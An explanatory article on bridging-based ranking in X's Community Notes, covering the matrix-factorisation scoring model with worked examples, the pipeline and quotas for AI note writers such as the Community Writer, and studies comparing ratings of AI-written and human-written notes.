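# Bridging algorithms applied to language-model outputs and AI alignment

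## What is a bridging score and how is it computed?

A bridging algorithm ranks texts by a bridging score, which measures how well each text wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Ordinary ranking systems add up clicks, likes or votes, so a text that pleases one large group can finish first even if everyone outside the group rejects it. A bridging algorithm discounts such one-sided support and favours cross-group approval, meaning approval from members of two or more groups that tend to rate texts differently.

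The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on the social network X. Its designers built it for notes written by people, but language models now write some of the notes, and researchers have proposed training language models on the scores. That has made bridging a topic in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people want. People want different things, and a score for cross-group approval is one way to combine their conflicting judgments into a single target.

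The technology researcher Aviv Ovadya coined the term "bridging-based ranking" in a white paper, for ranking that rewards behaviour likely to produce good interactions across a divided audience. A team at Twitter (now X) was developing the Community Notes algorithm at about the same time. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the team's account of the algorithm, notes that Ovadya's paper used it as an example. In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to "bridging systems", which include recommender systems and governance. Similar approaches predated the white paper. One group had made a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked, and Polis, an online consultation tool, sorts participants into opinion clusters and promotes statements that find agreement across them. Community Notes instead gives each rater a position on a continuous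 scale.

### Who writes, who rates and what readers see

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note that corrects a post or adds context to it, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers can only rate notes at first, and they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match each note's final status. Automated accounts called AI note writers also draft notes through X's public interface, and the same human raters evaluate them.

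Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings. Once enough people with differing viewpoints have rated it, the algorithm can change its status to Helpful or Not Helpful. Only Helpful notes appear under the post for all users. The algorithm recalculates as new ratings arrive, so a note can later lose its Helpful status and disappear from the post, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. *Request a Note* (2025) reports a rerun that gave 99.7% of notes the same status X had given them.

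### The model

The raw material is a very large table with a row for each rater, a column for each note and a rating in a small fraction of the cells. Helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a standard technique in recommender systems: it looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together reproduce the ratings in the filled cells. Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating of note n by rater u as

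r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ, the global intercept, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater intercept, is the leniency of this particular rater.
- f_u and f_n, the rater factor and the note factor, are positions on a viewpoint axis. Their product is positive when rater and note lie on the same side of zero and negative when they lie on opposite sides, so it raises the prediction for a sympathetic rater and lowers it for a hostile one.
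- i_n, the note intercept, is the part of the note's ratings that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. It is the note's helpfulness score, and it serves as the bridging score.

A shopping or film site would use the product f_u · f_n to recommend the items closest to each user's taste. Community Notes estimates the same product so that it can exclude its effect from a note's score.

The algorithm infers each rater's factor from ratings alone, without political labels. The more similarly two raters judge the same notes, the closer their factors are, and the resulting axis reflects whichever disagreement best explains the ratings. On X, that disagreement is largely political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared X's factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it tracks the left-right divide, a result that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) cite in *Two Fault Lines*.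 In X's data, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, follow the platform's convention and count raters below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right and the rest as neutral.

### Why one-sided support hardly raises the score

Many combinations of these numbers would fit the ratings about equally well. The algorithm picks the combination that minimises a loss, which adds the squared prediction errors to a penalty on large parameters (statisticians call the penalty regularisation). Written out in full, the loss is

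Σ (actual rating − r_un)² + λ_i (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + λ_f (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

where the first sum runs over all ratings and the others over all raters or all notes. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so an intercept costs five times as much as a factor of the same size. They did this on purpose. Showing a bad note to the public seemed to them worse than missing a good one, and expensive intercepts force the model to explain as much as it can by viewpoint first.

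Suppose ten raters, all with a rater factor of +1, rate a note 0.6 higher than μ and their own leniency would predict. A note intercept of 0.6 or a note factor of 0.6 would account for that. Under the penalties, the best fit is a mixture, with about 0.5 in the factor and only 0.1 in the intercept. If five of the raters instead have a factor of +1 and five have −1, with the same ratings, a note factor doesn't help, because whatever it adds to the prediction for one side it subtracts for the other. The intercept therefore accounts for almost the whole difference and comes out at 0.59, about six times as high as when all ten raters were on the same side.

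Notes with few ratings have a further handicap. If all the other parameters stay fixed, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) show in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, the note intercept equals

i_n = (sum of viewpoint-adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + λ_i)

A viewpoint-adjusted rating is what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u · f_n. Without λ_i in the denominator this would be a plain average. With it, the score moves toward zero, and it moves furthest when ratings are scarce. Taken alone the pull is mild at X's setting, about 3% with five ratings and 0.3% with fifty. More can be lost through the factor, since the first handful of raters may happen to lean the same way, and then the note stays in the position of the one-sided note above until the other side turns up. When Li and Bakker rescored notes using only the people who had rated every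 note on a post, which left roughly eight ratings per note, the mean score of human-written notes fell from 0.24 to 0.18. (The subset also covered fewer posts, so the missing ratings may not account for the whole drop.)

The same penalty keeps a new rater's factor near zero until they have a rating history. Goyal and colleagues consider this a weakness because the model treats an unknown rater as neutral, and so attributes their judgment almost entirely to the intercept.

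### A worked example

Take a pool of 100 raters, 80 on the left with a rater factor of −1 and 20 on the right with a rater factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic short, set μ and the rater intercepts to zero and leave out the penalties. Note A wins the approval of 90% of the left raters and 30% of the right raters. For the model to match both groups, two equations must hold:

i_n − f_n = 0.90

i_n + f_n = 0.30

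The solution is i_n = 0.60 and f_n = −0.30. Note B has the approval of 65% of each group, which gives i_n = 0.65 and f_n = 0. A simple count of the pool puts A well ahead, at 0.78 against 0.65. The bridging score puts B ahead. (These scores stand on the scale of raw approval. In the real fit μ and the rater intercepts remove a common part first, so 0.60 here is not comparable with X's cut-offs.)

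With rater factors of −1 and +1, the note intercept is the average of the two groups' approval rates. Each group has half the weight, whether it has 80 members or 20, but high approval in one group can still offset low approval in the other. For example, all of the left raters and 40% of the right raters approve of a third note, C, so its intercept is 0.7.

| Note | Left approval | Right approval | Raw average | Viewpoint-neutral score | Approval in the less satisfied group |
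|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Note C scores higher than note B even though most of the right-hand group rejected note C. Strong support on one side can still offset a fair amount of rejection on the other, so a high bridging score does not guarantee that both sides approve.

The example also assumes that the zero of the viewpoint axis lies exactly halfway between the camps. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone cannot determine where zero is. Adding the same constant to every rater factor and adjusting the note intercepts to compensate leaves every predicted rating unchanged, but it may change the order of the notes. In the pool above, the mean rater factor is −0.6. Moving zero to that mean puts left raters at −0.4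 and right raters at +1.6. Solving for note A again gives an intercept of 0.78, its raw average, and A ranks above B again.

The penalties determine where the fit places its zero point. Gamba and colleagues show that under the usual squared penalties, and if a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning, zero moves part of the way from the true neutral point toward the mean rater. In their simulations, with equal penalties on rater factors and note intercepts, it moved about halfway for moderately skewed pools. A halfway shift would give note A a score of 0.69, still ahead of B; B would rank first only if the shift were under about 28%. X's heavier penalty on intercepts counteracts the shift, though the shift's size also depends on the number of notes per rater and how widely viewpoints spread. The correction for a lopsided pool is therefore partial, and a majority among the raters keeps some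 of its advantage. Gamba and colleagues suggest using information from outside the ratings, such as notes that experts have already judged, or requiring high approval on each side separately.

### From score to status

In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful at an intercept of 0.40 or more and Not Helpful at −0.08 or less, and otherwise stayed at Needs More Ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still applies both cut-offs in its replication of X's core scorer. There is now also a limit on the note's own factor. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) states that to become Helpful, a note needs an intercept above 0.4 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and Andreou and Sirivianos list the same factor limit as part of the deployed system. This limit excludes the most lopsided notes however high their intercept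 is, which an average alone would not do.

The model also runs more than once. Wojcik and colleagues first dropped raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five, then fitted the model and gave every note a provisional status. Next, they checked each rater's early ratings, made before a status could have influenced them, and removed anyone who had matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time. They also excluded ratings from contributors whose own notes had done badly. The filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, and a second fit on the rest produced the final scores. X has since added separate models for topics and for groups of raters, minimum counts of helpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters select. In a snapshot from June 2026 with 2.33 million notes and 212.9 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had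 published only 10.85% of the notes.

Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether one viewpoint axis is enough. The original team used only one because their dataset was small (3,261 raters after filtering) and a second barely improved the predictions. On the 2026 data, a second axis cut the error on held-out ratings by 6%, and a third added almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, since notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. Their tests support the existence of the axis better than they support this interpretation. Whatever the axis represents, publication rates differ sharply along it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X had published 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The outlying notes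 also have low intercepts in a two-axis fit, so adding an axis would not get them published unless X also changed its publication rule. On X, "people who usually disagree" therefore means people who disagree along one mostly political axis.

### Did the score pick better notes?

Before Birdwatch adopted matrix factorisation, a note needed at least 84% helpful ratings, regardless of who gave them. Wojcik and colleagues compared the two methods in surveys of Twitter users, in which some respondents saw a misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, with 7,387 respondents, notes chosen by matrix factorisation made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The team also used that survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, so the 41% is probably an overestimate. In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935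 respondents and new notes, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The December survey also asked how helpful the notes were. Compared with the baselines, notes from the new algorithm gained about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans, as one would hope if the older methods had served one side less well. Approval was still uneven, with nearly 80% of Democrats but close to half of Republicans calling the algorithm's selections somewhat or extremely helpful. All of the authors worked at Twitter. On the live platform, people who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post, according to the summary in Mohammadi and colleagues.

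### Terms from machine learning

A bridging score can be used to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on selected examples or on feedback, to change how it behaves. A reward model learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate a text they have not seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n selection generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, without changing the language model.

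*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes a version of this training called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), in which the reward is a predicted note intercept. The reward model would first predict how various types of rater would judge a draft, then combine the predictions into one number.

Any such scheme needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the approval of several groups into a single score. The average gives each group the same weight and lets gains in one offset losses in another. The minimum is the approval rate of the least satisfied group. The product multiplies the approval rates, so it drops steeply when any of them nears zero. In the example, note C scores higher than note B on the average, 0.70 to 0.65. B scores higher on the minimum, 0.65 to 0.40, and slightly higher on the product, 0.42 to 0.40.

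## How do language models write Community Notes on X?

On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI note writer. X said in the announcement, reproduced in The Week (2025), that the AI's notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives". A day earlier, Li and colleagues had proposed the same arrangement, in which people and models both write notes but only people decide which to show.

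According to the launch text in BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, a first group of writers was due later that month, but X did not admit the first one until 2 September (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the small independent bot that wrote the first AI-written note to reach the public.

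Miller and colleagues belong to X's Community Notes team. Their paper documents the public interface and the Community Writer, the team's AI note writer and the largest on the platform. Most of their figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when the team paused all updates to measure a stable system.

### The interface and the entrance test

An AI note writer can use the interface to fetch posts that may need a note, get a draft evaluated, submit or delete a note, and look up the status and ratings of its submitted notes. According to X's developer guide, a note can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. The writer also has to classify the post as misleading or not and, if it is misleading, give a reason, such as a factual error, manipulated media or missing context. Raters see purple text that identifies the note as AI-generated.

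A new account starts in test mode, where its notes stay hidden. It can leave test mode only after its 50 most recent notes pass three checks. At least 95% must have links that load, and at least 98% must pass an automated classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the claims in the post and avoids opinion. X made ClaimOpinion by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small open language model, on the tags and statuses that past notes received. Developers can request a ClaimOpinion score for any draft before they submit it.

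The pass marks are based on the scores of past Helpful notes. At least 30% of a new bot's notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This standard is lenient, because 80% of Helpful notes clear the first mark by definition, while a bot needs only 30% of its notes to clear it. Of the 65 accounts that had started the test, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed on ClaimOpinion and 47 passed. Fifteen of the 47 never published a note, and 19 of the other 32 accounts were still active.

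None of the three checks tests whether a note is true. A link has to load, but the linked page doesn't have to support the note. X leaves that judgment to the raters.

### Four feeds of candidate posts

People can write a note on any post, but AI note writers must choose from feeds that X supplies. X selects posts for these feeds based on how strongly users have signalled that a post needs checking. Users can do this explicitly, by clicking the "Request a Community Note" button, or implicitly, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok in a reply whether the post is true. X also considers how often a requester's earlier requests led to Helpful notes.

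| Feed | Minimum signal | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One implicit signal | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

A post usually appears in the XXL feed first and reaches the smaller feeds as signals accumulate, so choosing a feed means trading speed against certainty. The Small feed has the highest concentration of posts that later receive a Helpful note, but half of its posts are more than ten hours old. The XXL feed is 57 times larger but contains only three times as many posts on which a human note succeeded. A tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of publication.

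Every admitted writer can use the Small feed. The Large and XL feeds are open to writers with at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% or more, and no more than 10% of notes rated Not Helpful. For the XXL feed, a writer also needs at least 100 more notes rated Helpful than rated Not Helpful over the past 90 days.

### Hit rate and daily quotas

Raters are volunteers, and their time is the scarce resource in the system. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with the status Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten. An AI note writer that flooded the queue would make this worse, so X limits each writer's daily submissions according to its hit rate:

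hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

X calculates the rate over the past 14 days. It leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no final status, so that writers don't lose quota for covering obscure posts. It also calculates a rate over the writer's last 100 notes and uses the higher of the two.

Suppose that a writer's counted notes from the past two weeks include 30 Helpful, 6 Not Helpful and 164 unresolved ones. Its hit rate is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12%. For rates between 10% and 15%, the formula is

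daily quota = 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10)

which gives this writer 110 notes a day. The quota rises faster as the hit rate improves. A rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500.

Some special rules override the formula. A writer with fewer than 20 notes in total may submit ten a day. If at least three of a writer's last five notes with a final status were Not Helpful, the limit drops to five a day, and if at least eight of the last ten were, it drops to two. In all other cases, the limit can't exceed five times the average number of notes the writer submitted per day over the past 30 days. If the writer in the example had averaged 14 notes a day, its limit would be 70 instead of 110.

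This formula doesn't apply to human note writers. Among human-written notes with a final status or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, so the hit rate (the difference between the two) was 1.4%. An AI note writer with that rate would get the lowest daily limit, five notes.

### How the Community Writer produces a note

According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses only the public interface and has the same entrance test, feeds and quotas as any other AI note writer. The team has released its code and prompts under an open-source licence.

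The Community Writer first chooses posts with a small neural network called the Notable Post Model, which estimates the chance that a post will receive a Helpful note. It uses the post's text, age and language, its likes, replies and views, and the author's following and history of notes. The team trains it on past posts from the feeds, and a post counts as a positive example if any writer's note on it became Helpful. A false post on which raters could not agree therefore counts as a negative example, like a harmless one. The model also learns to skip posts that too few people see, because a note there would probably never collect ten ratings. The Community Writer doesn't apply this filter to the Small feed. On the XXL feed, the filter lets through only 17% of posts.

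Posts that pass go into queues, with the smallest feeds and the highest predicted chances first. Within each queue, the newest post comes first, so a backlog delays only older posts.

Two language models then research each post and write drafts. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt. Its instructions are to consider whether the post is misleading and whether the error is serious enough for readers to want a note, and to write concise, objective and well-sourced text. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. It needs only a short prompt, to which the system adds the sources users suggested most often when requesting a note. Both models can search the web, open pages and images, and search public posts, profiles and videos on X. Either can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or it finds no adequate source.

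Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one. This is best-of-n selection, using the same public model that serves as an entrance test.

The chosen drafts then go through a series of filters, which the team calls rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It can do its own research, and it predicts whether this note on this post will become Helpful. The system samples it five times and applies a looser threshold to posts for which user demand is stronger.
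- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's own track record: its 100 latest Helpful notes and its 100 latest failures. Its prompt allows a rejection only if the draft repeats a specific, identifiable pattern from the failures.
- The Screenshot Rejector checks sources for posts with pictures or video. It receives images of the post and of the full source pages. If a note claims that a photo is old or out of context, for example, the source has to contain exactly the same photo. A draft that fails the first check gets three more and must pass all of them.

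The first two rejectors predict how raters will judge a draft, while the Screenshot Rejector examines the evidence. If a draft from each model passes the rejectors, the system submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the Grok 4.20 draft.

If the system first handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can reconsider the post after a 45-minute wait, when more users may have reacted or suggested sources. The Notable Post Model scores the post again, and the writers may make another attempt. If a submitted note has not become Helpful, the system repeats the whole writing process one hour and three hours later, and a Revision Rejector compares the old and new versions. A revision must offer a substantial improvement, such as a new claim, a better source or tighter text, because a second note on the same post takes up more of the raters' time.

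### Deleting notes after early ratings

Once a note has three ratings, the Community Writer checks every minute whether to withdraw it. Its Deletion Model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that uses counts to estimate the probability that the note will fail. The counts cover the helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings so far, and the reasons raters ticked, such as insufficient sourcing. X supplies these counts separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, so the model can distinguish a note that both sides dislike from one that only one side dislikes. With three or four ratings, it deletes a note only if the estimated probability of failure is very high, and from the fifth rating on it applies a lower threshold.

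Deleting a note that will probably fail saves raters time and protects the writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the denominator of the hit rate, but a Not Helpful note is also subtracted from the numerator. If the writer in the earlier example had deleted its six Not Helpful notes before they reached that status, its hit rate would have been 30 / 200, or 15%, and its quota would have been 200 notes a day instead of 110. Only writers with at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days can see ratings in real time, so beginners can't use this method.

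### Smaller writers

Young's bot wrote notes with far fewer parts. Perplexity's search model gathered sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one note and checked that the linked page supported it. Claude also filtered out sarcastic posts, notes that merely denied an event, and trivial corrections. Young describes no model for choosing posts, no competing drafts, and no revision or deletion after submission.

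Other independent writers have added their own safeguards. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that covers only US politics and cites only links returned by a search. If the language model writes a web address itself, the program discards the draft, because an earlier version of the bot invented links.

Access to sources is harder to fix. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, and that retrieving posts from X would require paying for access to X's data or to Grok. When an election official explains an incident only on social media, the bot has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the explanation elsewhere. The Community Writer can read all public posts on X while it researches a note, which gives it an advantage even if the entrance test and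 quotas are the same for everyone.

### From drafts to Helpful notes

Miller and colleagues report how many posts reached each stage of the Community Writer in the four weeks of June 2026. The last row is the sum of the others.

| Feed or queue | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note | Helpful as share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
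| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
| Second attempts | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 | 5.2% |
| Revisions | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 | 5.7% |
| Total | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 | 9.1% |

Each row counts posts within one feed or queue, not individual notes. The same post can appear in more than one row, since every post in the revision queue had already received a note. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, treats the total as about 240,000 draft notes, but the number of texts was probably higher, because the two models can write up to six drafts for one post. The totals are best understood as attempts: about 240,000 times the system had at least one draft for a post, about 40,000 times it submitted something, and about 3,600 times a note became Helpful. (The team took the statuses on 30 June, so notes from the last few days had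 little time to collect ratings. The figures also exclude collaborative notes, a pilot feature that can produce several notes on one post.)

Five out of six attempts ended before any person saw a note, and about one in 66 produced a Helpful note. The rejectors were strictest on the XXL feed, where 12% of drafted posts led to a submission, compared with 30% on the Large feed. As a result, submitted notes succeeded about as often on the XXL feed as on the Small feed, even though misleading posts are much rarer on the XXL feed. Second attempts and revisions did worse and together produced under 4% of the Helpful notes.

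This filtering allows the Community Writer to work at scale. More than half of its submissions came from the XL and XXL feeds. Other AI note writers took 64% of their notes from the Small feed and 31% from the Large feed, where they could reach a good hit rate with less filtering.

### Speed and coverage

The large feeds also let the Community Writer start early. On posts with notes from both the Community Writer and someone else, it submitted the first note 60% of the time, excluding notes later withdrawn. When compared only with other AI note writers, it was first 95% of the time. The Community Writer wrote 52% of Helpful notes, but its notes received 55% of the views of Helpful notes, which Miller and colleagues attribute to its speed. The difference is small and could also arise if the Community Writer covered more popular posts.

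The saving in raters' time is larger. The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes in June but received only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top writers, a status X reserves for contributors with a strong record. Part of that advantage comes from deletion, which stops failing notes from collecting more ratings, so the figure measures how efficiently the system uses raters more than how well it writes.

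Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals, 30% had only human-written ones, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes mostly add to human ones, and they observe that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and on those that require nuance. But the 42% is an upper limit on what AI added in June, because some of those posts would have received a human note if an AI-written one had not been there first, and the data can't show how many.

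The number of notes that become Helpful each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI note writer arrived, and 20 September 2026. This compares two dates without a control group, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed on X during the year. Still, the total would not have grown like this if AI notes had merely replaced human ones, and the increase is the best evidence so far that the interface has expanded the supply of Helpful notes.

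## Do opposed raters prefer AI-written notes to human-written ones?

The number of Helpful notes can rise just because more notes are written, so a fair test of whether raters prefer AI-written notes has to compare them with human-written notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker ran such a test with their own bot. Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, the bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. In total, 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

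The bot was much simpler than X's Community Writer. Grok-4-fast, instructed to include sources from across the political spectrum, searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The bot skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they did not seem misleading, and another 6.9% because it found too little evidence. It received no notes or ratings from anyone else.

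X labels AI-written notes, so the results describe how raters respond to text they know is AI-written, and their feelings about AI may have influenced their ratings. The results also cover only one bot. Li and Bakker excluded all other AI note writers because they could not inspect how those worked. They cite Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a descriptive analysis of all AI note writers.

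### Human notes had a head start

The bot's notes did worse on the plainest measure, Helpful status, which X gave to 13.1% of them and 18.0% of the human notes. But only 1.1% of the bot's notes ended up Not Helpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes, and the mean helpfulness scores were nearly equal (0.25 and 0.24).

Timing explains much of this combination. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the bot had to wait until enough users had flagged the post. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the bot's. An earlier note is visible for longer and in a more prominent position, so it collects more ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. About 30% of the AI notes had fewer than ten ratings, compared with 14% of the human notes. Having fewer than ten in practice rules out Helpful status, and a shortage of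 ratings also pulls the helpfulness score toward zero.

Li and Bakker checked this by comparing only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The 190 AI notes and 215 human notes had similar numbers of ratings, and their Helpful rates were 21.6% and 22.8%, too close to tell apart. The bot's deficit therefore largely disappears when timing is similar, although only 12% of its notes had a human counterpart written that close in time. Helpful rates were also about equal (27.9% and 27.0%) among notes with at least 30 ratings, but this check is less convincing because the number of ratings a note attracts may depend on how well it is doing.

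Li and Bakker used two other methods for their main results. One analyses individual ratings instead of final statuses. The other recalculates the scores using only people who rated every note on a post.

### The advantage depends on the rater's viewpoint

The first analysis predicts each rating, on X's scale from 0 to 1, from three things: whether the note was AI-written, the rater factor f, and the square of f. The squared term allows the AI advantage to shrink toward both ends of the viewpoint axis. Each rater also has a separate baseline, so that lenient raters don't distort the comparison, and so does each note. The fitted equations are

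predicted rating of a human note = 0.785 − 0.015f − 0.175f²

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

For raters from left (negative f) to right (positive f), the equations give the following:

| Rater factor | Human note | AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.001 |
| −0.50 | 0.749 | 0.849 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.104 |
| +0.50 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| +0.75 | 0.675 | 0.607 | −0.068 |

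The AI notes' advantage peaks at about 0.11, slightly left of centre. It falls to zero near f = 0.55 on the right but only near f = −1 on the left. Beyond 0.55, the equation predicts that raters prefer the human notes.

Left-leaning and neutral raters clearly preferred notes from the AI bot Li and Bakker studied to human-written ones. Moderately right-leaning raters were close to indifferent, and those further right probably preferred the human notes, so it is too strong to say that both sides prefer AI notes. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes receive more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of their group averages. Averaged per note, left-leaning raters called 79.6% of AI notes and 68.1% of human notes helpful, compared with 89.6% and 76.8% for neutral raters and 73.1% and 67.5% for right-leaning raters. But these averages count a note with two ratings as heavily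 as one with two hundred, and they don't adjust for who did the rating. When Li and Bakker put the same three groups into their statistical model, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

The exact crossing point is uncertain, because a curve with a single bend can fit the middle of the axis well and the ends badly. Other versions of the model put the crossing closer to the centre. If notes on the same post share a baseline, the advantage at f = 0 drops to 0.066 and reaches zero near f = 0.38. A plain regression without separate baselines gives an advantage of 0.082 at f = 0 and a crossing near f = 0.42. In all three versions, the advantage is gone by f = 0.55.

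A lopsided preference like this can still raise a bridging score. Suppose half the raters have a factor of −0.5 and half +0.5, and leave out the penalties. Gains of 0.100 on the left and 0.013 on the right then add about 0.06 to the note intercept and move the note factor about 0.09 to the left. Nearly all of the extra approval comes from one side, but the other side hasn't withdrawn any, so the average goes up. (The gradient might come from a slant in the notes, from their choice of sources or from attitudes to the AI label, and these ratings can't separate the three.)

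The AI notes' advantage at the centre remains in several other checks. It is 0.105 after adjusting for how long after publication each rating came, and 0.096 on the posts that had both kinds of note. Controlling for length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity reduces it only to 0.088, so these surface features account for little of the advantage.

### The same people rating both notes

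Li and Bakker's second analysis removes the difference in audiences by using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. There were 13,721 such ratings, covering 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The recalculated scores averaged 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. After an adjustment for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small next to the 0.40 that a note needs for Helpful status. The recalculated statuses did not differ significantly, with 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes reaching Helpful.

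People who rated every note on a post closely matched other raters in leniency and political leaning, which reduces the concern that they are unusual. The unknown order in which they read the notes is harder to correct for. A rater who learns from one note that a photo is old may judge the next note differently, and rerunning the algorithm can't remove that effect.

The preference for AI notes looks even milder in paired ratings. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. When the ratings differed, they favored the AI note 54.4% of the time. Many raters probably decide first whether the post needs correcting, then give any competent note on it the same rating.

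X's own scores show no clear winner. In 1,020 pairs of notes on the same post, the AI note had the higher score 52.3% of the time. Some posts contributed many pairs, and when each post counts equally, the figure is 46.4%. Both figures are within the margin of error of 50%. These scores come from the full set of ratings, so they include the effect of the bot's timing handicap.

### Better sources, but more unnecessary notes

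The tags that raters tick as reasons suggest what they liked. To keep heavily rated notes from dominating, Li and Bakker averaged the tags within each post. Raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings for AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. Praise for unbiased language was also slightly more common for AI notes, at 48.3% against 45.5%. Raters complained of argumentative or biased wording in 15.4% of critical ratings for AI notes, compared with 22.3% for human notes. Complaints about speculation and missing sources were also less common for AI notes.

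Raters complained that a note was incorrect about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%), a difference well within chance. The tags therefore suggest that raters saw the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, but they don't show that raters found them more accurate.

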